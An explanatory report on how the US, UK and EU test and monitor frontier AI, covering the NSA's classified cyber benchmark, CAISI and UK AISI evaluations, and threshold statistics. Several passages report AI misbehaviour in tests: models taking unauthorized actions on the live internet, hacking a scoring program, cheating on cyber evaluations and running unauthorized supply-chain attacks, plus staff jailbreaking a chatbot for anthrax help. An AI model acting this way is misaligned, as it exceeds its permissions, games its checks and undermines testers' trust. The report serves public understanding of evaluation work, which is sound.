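# How governments monitor frontier AI capabilities and use independent technical advisers

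## Why do governments need to watch frontier AI, and which bodies do it?

Governments monitor frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems, to learn what these systems can do, who has them and how quickly they are improving. Private companies build nearly all of them, so a government has to rely on the company, its own tests or its spies to find out whether a new model can break into a bank's network or help someone make a nerve agent. In the United States, intelligence agencies, cybersecurity agencies and a small civilian testing center do this work. Britain and the European Union have their own bodies.

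A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model on the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Because a general-purpose model may write software, translate contracts and answer questions about chemistry, nobody can infer its dangers from its intended use. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to be above a classified threshold of cyber capability.

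A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. To measure hacking ability, testers collect tasks with known solutions, such as copies of real programs in which someone has already found a security hole. They give the model the tools a human attacker would use, set a limit on time and money, and count the tasks it completes. Because the count means little on its own, they compare it with the results of an earlier model or human experts. Biology is harder to test because no one can let a user build a real pathogen with the model's help. Testers instead use written questions, or trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

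Failure on such a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a more skilful tester with better tools might have got it to succeed. Success is stronger evidence of what the model can do, since a model that breaks into the test system can break into systems of that kind.

### Why the state no longer knows most

Governments have to ask the developers of frontier AI how far the technology has advanced. In earlier secret weapons research, the state held that information itself. During the Manhattan Project, the American government paid for the laboratories, owned the results and decided which scientists could learn them.

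Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank) that the US government has become one of the biggest buyers of AI systems that it did not design, could not reproduce and would struggle to give up. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Officials therefore need to understand these models as buyers who will depend on them, and also because criminals or foreign states might misuse similar ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order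 reflects both concerns, treating AI as a strategic asset and as a new route of attack.

The reversal is only partial, though, because governments still hold most of the secret knowledge about weapons and about what foreign hackers are doing. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* from Horizon, which places technical experts in government offices. A company whose model gives a confident answer about warhead design cannot easily tell whether the answer is right, because the facts needed to check it are secret. A proper test therefore needs both the company's model and the government's knowledge.

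### Three things a government may want to know

Nobody outside a company can test what its model can do before release unless the company gives them access. Spying is of limited use for domestic companies because American rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect on companies incorporated in the United States, so the government has to rely on cooperation or legal compulsion. For example, in April 2026, before the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon. Such questioning gives officials a company's own description of its model. Pre-release testing by an outside body gives them evidence to check that description against.

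**What rivals' models can do.** A Chinese company will not normally let the NSA examine its models. However, some Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing body in the US Department of Commerce, was therefore able to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 without the developer's permission. But governments cannot use a downloaded model to learn what a company's unreleased models can do, or how the Chinese military uses the company's technology. For that they need intelligence from intercepted communications, human sources, and analysts who can interpret chip purchases and technical papers. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and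 analysing intelligence on foreign AI, including hardware, models, their uses and the policies around them. A proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would go further and give the Pentagon a dedicated cell to continuously track the progress of China and other adversaries.

**How fast both are changing.** Bessent called the capabilities of Mythos a "step function change", or sudden jump. Testing Mythos alone could not show whether that was true. To tell a jump from a steady climb, testers need the scores of earlier models on the same tasks, under the same limits of time and money. If three successive models solve 20, 30 and 40 tasks out of 100, a fourth that solves 50 is on trend, while one that solves 90 is a jump. Once models solve nearly every task, further improvement no longer shows up in the score, so testers must write harder tasks and run the old models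 on those too.

The pace of AI progress also affects how useful the other findings are. A report that a rival is six months behind is reassuring if six months brings small improvements. If six months is enough to go from a clumsy hacking assistant to an expert one, the same gap may matter a great deal, and a report that took four months to write is mostly out of date.

### Who does the watching

No government has assigned all of this to a single body. The table lists the main bodies and the part of each that deals with frontier AI.

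| Body | Role in monitoring frontier AI |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Signals intelligence and the security of classified systems; its director decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| Director of National Intelligence, US | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and leads the collection and analysis of foreign AI |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), US | Human sources and analysis of foreign technology |
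| CAISI, US | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers; also tests foreign models |
| Energy Department's national laboratories, US | Supercomputers, weapons expertise and places to run classified tests |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Defends civilian federal networks; helps to design the classified test of cyber capability |
| Treasury, US | Protects the financial sector; helps to design the same test and the scheme for pre-release access |
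| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and GCHQ, UK | UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government; GCHQ handles signals intelligence and, through its National Cyber Security Centre, cyber defense |
| AI Office, EU | Part of the European Commission; supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand information from developers and to evaluate their models, while the scheme in US Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The EU has no intelligence service comparable to the NSA or GCHQ, and its member states keep that work for themselves.

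The American rows of the table are also less settled than they look. Horizon notes that Treasury had very little role in AI policy six months before the June directives gave it a leading one, and that Commerce, which the directives barely mention, became more central again within weeks. Nguyen sees a broader shift, in which the Trump administration has moved much of frontier-model testing into the national security agencies. The Biden administration had run it through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI also has a budget of just $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

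The federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). As part of the change, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is the same body, and most documents about its work use the older name.

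### Secrets, clearances and advisers

Much of what these agencies learn is classified, and three separate ideas govern who may see it.

In the American system, an official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Before someone gets a security clearance, investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and other background, and an agency decides whether to trust them with secrets up to a given level. A cleared person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information has found that they require it for an official task.

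People outside government often confuse having a security clearance with having access to particular intelligence. A computer scientist with a Top Secret clearance who advises the Energy Department on simulations has no right to read an NSA report about a Chinese laboratory. The most sensitive intelligence is held in compartments, each with its own access list, and the clearance only makes the scientist eligible to be added to one.

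The inner workings of an unreleased model are usually a trade secret, which the developer protects by contract and by restricting access. A security clearance does not cover these secrets, so an expert who is to compare a company's unreleased model with the intelligence on a foreign one needs both a clearance and a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

Which experts should get it depends partly on whom they work for. Officials can exercise government authority and answer to a chain of command. Contractors have a reason to please the agency that hired them if their contract is up for renewal. Most of the national laboratories fall between the two. They are federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run mainly for a government sponsor. Employees of an AI company may know more about its models than anyone in government, but the company pays them,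 often partly in shares.

An independent adviser, in the strict sense, offers judgment but makes no decisions, and does not rely for a living on the agency that receives the advice or on the companies it concerns. Few people with current knowledge of frontier models fit that description perfectly. For example, a professor may have a research grant from a developer, and a former employee may still own stock. US law also sets the boundary differently, since the government can appoint an outside expert as a "special government employee", a temporary or part-time official under modified ethics rules who can keep an outside career.

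Advisers from outside government are not necessarily independent. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips those companies use, both sit on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and have a large stake in what the government decides. Trump's order in NSPM-11 for a Strategic Reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" also blurs this distinction, since the phrase would cover both a university researcher and a developer's chief scientist.

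### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Britain launches its AI Safety Institute.
- August 2024: NIST agrees with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their major new models before and after release, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service describes.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
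- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, and Bessent calls in the heads of the largest American banks the same day.
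- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department uses export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, as Horizon reports.
- 1 August 2026: the White House meets its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but keeps the contents to itself, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
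- 27 August 2026: a senior NSA official wants access to "all" AI models, reports DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
- September 2026: the framework is still unpublished, as the CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* story notes.
- 4 October 2026: Trump names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", in the account of ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).
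- 5 October 2026: Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, writes DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.
- 8 November 2026: the Associated Press reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.
- December 2026: the task force's 120 days are still running.

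## How do American security agencies test models before release?

The main American scheme for testing frontier models before release comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The scheme deals only with hacking. The Energy Department tests models for nuclear risks under separate arrangements, and NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, orders tests of the AI systems that security agencies intend to use themselves.

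### What the June order sets up

In the order published in the Federal Register, Trump gave three officials 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA director, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, the president's science adviser, and the head of NIST. The order assigns the whole job to the three officials, but the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead for the test and Treasury for the arrangement with companies.

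The group had to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models' hacking abilities. It also had to work out the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold or deciding which models cross it, and DiMolfetta takes it to mean the latter. In practice the NSA director probably makes the final decision on both, and critics object to one agency setting and applying the same standard.

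Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the designation. The NSA only has to share its assessment "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the agency decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A company's refusal would still prevent testing before release, because the NSA could run its tasks only once the model was on sale.

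A participating developer can ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the public gets the model after those partners, though press accounts often shorten the provision to 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave only five would still comply. The order sets conditions for access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks or steals the model.

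The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives two purposes, to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power and banking, but lists no criteria for choosing partners. The idea is to give defenders a head start. For example, a water plant's operators could use a model to find and fix unknown holes in their software before an attacker can use the same model. Trump also told CISA in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

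Section 3 ends with a clause that stops officials from treating the section as authority for mandatory licensing. DiMolfetta calls this an explicit prohibition, but the clause does not limit the government's other powers. In the same month, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The directive was based on export controls, which the clause does not restrict. A company also could not easily sue the government for breaking the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

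### What was in place after the deadline

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of participating companies, and attending a briefing is weak evidence that a company has handed over a model.

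Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, without explaining the last two terms. The order, by contrast, defines the category by cyber capability alone. A closed-source model here is one whose developer does not release its trained parameters, so the framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington.

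One practical argument for the exclusion is that a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer its models anyway, but the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, which the government cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The administration was therefore promoting the same kind of model that it had exempted from the test. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies that they might still add open-weight models.

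Officials also asked companies for models as close to release as possible, although the order lets developers submit models still under development. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, because further training can change what a model can do. But developers often use a new model internally for some time before selling it. Nolan notes that a secret, unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a break-in at another company that summer. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent that kind of incident.

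Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During it, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These rules would make theft harder and may also keep the classified test tasks secret, since anyone who could read the testers' instructions to the model could learn them. But the company's engineers usually know best how to get good work out of their model, so restricting their access could lead the testers to underrate it.

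Government testing began before the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. In April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In June, White House officials previewed the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI then released the model only to customers the government had approved, while objecting that this should not become the normal procedure. It opened the model to the public in July. All this happened before the benchmark was due, so officials were influencing releases without a finished test.

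On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it. The NSA also has more than one reason to want access. DiMolfetta cites New York Times reporting that the agency was already using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Kosiba's remark therefore does not establish that the pre-release program was working.

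Later reporting suggests that the NSA does see unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that companies told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

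The government has not published the benchmark's tasks, the threshold, the names of any designated models, the companies taking part, the trusted partners or any results. Even allied governments do not know whether they could count as trusted partners. Only companies in the process receive details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so a smaller developer must decide whether to join a scheme it has not read. Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, since a list of the tasks a model can complete would help an attacker, but that reason does not apply to the names of the participants or the rules for choosing partners. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency in charge, argues that the public should be able to see and question the work.

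The secret framework is also separate from the accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors to check those controls. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without learning how well its model can hack.

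### How a benchmark leads to a designation

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but anyone who builds such a test has to choose the tasks, how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, how to score the results and where to set the threshold. Each choice can change which models exceed the threshold.

Hacking tasks range from spotting a flaw in a page of code to carrying out a whole attack, which means finding a way in, taking control of the machine and reaching the target. A model may be much better at one than the other. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against its own "critical" level for cyber risk and judged it better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably completing attacks from start to finish. It concluded that the model fell short of that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The tests included the web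 browsers Firefox and Chrome (Fortune, 2026). The same model would probably appear more dangerous on a benchmark made up mostly of flaw-finding tasks than on one made up of complete attacks.

Keeping the tasks secret also makes high scores easier to interpret. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a model may have already seen a public task and its solution. A high score could then reflect memory more than skill. Classified tasks avoid this problem as long as they stay classified.

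Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and may add a filter that blocks them. If testers leave these safeguards on, they mostly measure the safeguards, which an attacker might find a way around. To measure the underlying skill, testers switch off what they can and give the model plenty of computing time. Such tests can be hazardous. When Britain's AI Security Institute turned off important safeguards and gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access, the models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, Nextgov reports.

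Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can often try again, so a test that allowed only one attempt would greatly understate what they could do with the model.

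Testers also have to decide what counts as solving a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The choice is especially awkward in a hacking test, because a model that ignores the target and breaks into the scoring program has failed the task as written but has still shown that it can hack.

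Even a well-run test gives an uncertain score, because its tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. In a hypothetical benchmark with 40 tasks and a 50% threshold, a model that solves 18 tasks scores 45% and appears to fall below the threshold. The standard error, which estimates how much scores vary between samples, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, from about 30% to 60%. The threshold is well inside that interval, so the test cannot settle the designation.

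With 40 tasks, any result from 15 to 25 solved would leave the same doubt. To shrink the margin to 5 points either side, the testers would need about 380 tasks, and a realistic hacking task can take a lot of expert work to build. Without that many tasks, they need a rule for close cases. The invented model would be covered if the NSA designated every model whose interval reached above 50%, but not if the whole interval had to lie above 50%. Elicitation could matter even more than the choice of rule. If the testers allowed ten attempts at each task and the model then solved 30 of the 40, its interval would run from about 62% to 88%, clearly above the same threshold. The model would be the same, so a threshold means little without rules for how to run the test.

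The NSA also has to keep its threshold current as models improve. DiMolfetta notes that since Anthropic unveiled Mythos, developers have released a growing number of models with similar abilities. If the threshold stays where it is, the NSA will have to review more and more models. Raising it would keep the work manageable but exempt models with abilities that alarmed officials a few months earlier. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find a model's risks, and notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing will have.

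### Nuclear tests and the 2024 memorandum

The June order does not cover nuclear weapons, an area in which the government had worked with developers for longer. President Biden set out a design for testing models for nuclear risks in NSM-25, his national security memorandum of October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes the memorandum as a broad directive on safe development, talent and international cooperation, but NSM-25 also contained detailed orders on testing. Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks, a direct predecessor of Trump's benchmark. He told the civilian institute that later became CAISI to test at least two frontier models before release. He assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security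 Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads.

Biden wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, to be able to run classified and unclassified tests. Its staff would keep a set of automated tests up to date, and weapons experts would question models by hand. The Energy Department also had to arrange a secure way to move companies' models into its facilities, and to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

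In red-teaming, an expert questions a model by hand while posing as someone trying to build a weapon. The expert asks for help, follows up on the answers and judges whether the model has provided anything correct and useful that a good library would not. This requires far more judgment than a hacking test, in which a computer can record whether the attack succeeded.

The Atomic Energy Act makes it difficult to share the results with companies. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An NNSA expert who told a company that its model had answered a design question correctly might therefore be revealing a secret.

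The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the company. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was at a level of secrecy that the company's engineers could work with, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a preliminary test, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%.

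These figures describe only the filter, and what Claude knows about weapons remains classified. The test conversations were also artificial. Real users ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones, so even a tiny rate of false alarms could produce more wrong flags than right ones. Still, the company got a working safeguard without learning the secrets behind it, and there is no public evidence that the cyber benchmark achieved as much.

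### The testing methods that NSPM-11 orders

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention testing for nuclear risks, although a planned classified annex may. The Energy Department could continue testing under its own authority and its agreements with companies, but Biden's instructions and deadlines no longer bind it.

NSPM-11 instead concentrates on whether AI systems are fit for the government's own use. In the White House text, Trump gave the Pentagon (acting through the NSA director) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". The terms come from engineering. If an agency wants a model to summarize intercepted messages, for example, testers run it on sample messages and evaluate how often it omits important information. Verification then checks that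 the system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what analysts need, since the specification itself may be wrong.

The methods also have to cover upkeep, because companies update their models often and an update can make earlier test results out of date. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that companies cannot materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The version in use should therefore be the one that passed testing. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may eventually become public.

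Trump also ordered a plan for an AI test range, a dedicated place to try out systems for national security work, if Congress provides the money. Nguyen and Horowitz regard such facilities as essential because the value of a standard depends on how well it can be checked. A joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command, will assess how commercial models can run safely on the most secret networks, drawing on experts from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. The center will also help run joint red-team exercises with willing companies to protect their technology from theft.

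A model could pass all these tests and still be a covered frontier model under the June order. Cyber Command may want a model because it can hack reliably.

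## What do civilian testing institutes find out, and should they lead instead?

Civilian staff at CAISI were already testing frontier models for the US government before President Trump told the NSA to help build a classified benchmark. CAISI's closest counterpart is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model or block a release. UK AISI publishes many of its methods and scores, so outsiders can see how much a government learns from this kind of testing.

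### Two institutes without legal powers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has never written the center's duties into law, so a later secretary could undo Lutnick's decision. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The center's mandate is still broad. According to NIST's page for the center under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. They concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. They also compare American systems with foreign ones and defend American interests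 abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome. That last task is in tension with the others, since staff who are supposed to judge American models impartially must also promote American technology.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes UK AISI as much better connected. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025.

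It is also much richer. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of its $10 million budget and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. (The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth leaves out the loan.)

Both institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, reports that the British institute's staff includes many former employees of OpenAI and Google. The reporter watched four staff members try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to their own algorithm.

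Access depends on agreements with each developer. CAISI inherited the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements later that month without explanation, but the deletion does not show that the agreements ended.

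UK AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily. AISI says it expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and ways for society to withstand AI-related harm.

Published tests give some idea of the access institutes get. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved after further training. For a joint test in July 2026, the two institutes ran American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers do not necessarily need a copy of the trained parameters, since a company can run the model on its own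 computers and send back the answers.

### What UK AISI found when it tested hacking

UK AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, covering chemistry, biology and hacking. Its hacking results are the easiest to compare over time because it has given many models the same tasks.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the "flag"). UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025. The testers averaged the results of five attempts and allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

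A real attack requires many such steps in the right order. To test this, UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting from a foothold inside it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

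Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

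Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would still account for six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it had improved.

The results are also weak evidence about attacks on well-defended targets. Nobody monitors the network in either simulation, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

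By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. NIST reports that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps in the institutes' joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the leading models turned 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any code.

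### How fast the models are improving

To measure the trend, UK AISI calculates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes successfully 80% of the time. Task length here means how long a human expert would take. The testers run each model on a set of narrow hacking tasks. They timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

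In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The first estimate implies that the time horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year, and the second about 5.9-fold. To check whether the February figure depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

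Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, so Bessent's description of Mythos as a "step function change" was reasonable. However, UK AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The tests had also become too easy to settle the matter. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. UK AISI got these scores with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it deliberately keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. Governments therefore need the limit to track the trend, but they need tests without it to learn the worst an attacker could do.

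Two later findings complicate the scores. In July, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks tamper with a piece of software that many other programs rely on. The September test measured what a model does without permission, which ordinary capability scores don't measure.

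### What changed after the tests

The institutes' clearest effect has been on safeguards. Staff at both look for ways around a model's refusals and filters and report them to the company, which tries to block them, as UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

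There is less evidence that a high hacking score has changed a company's plans. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations when UK AISI published its results. The institute used the results to urge British organizations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and referred readers to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The advice is useful, but most of it already applied before Mythos.

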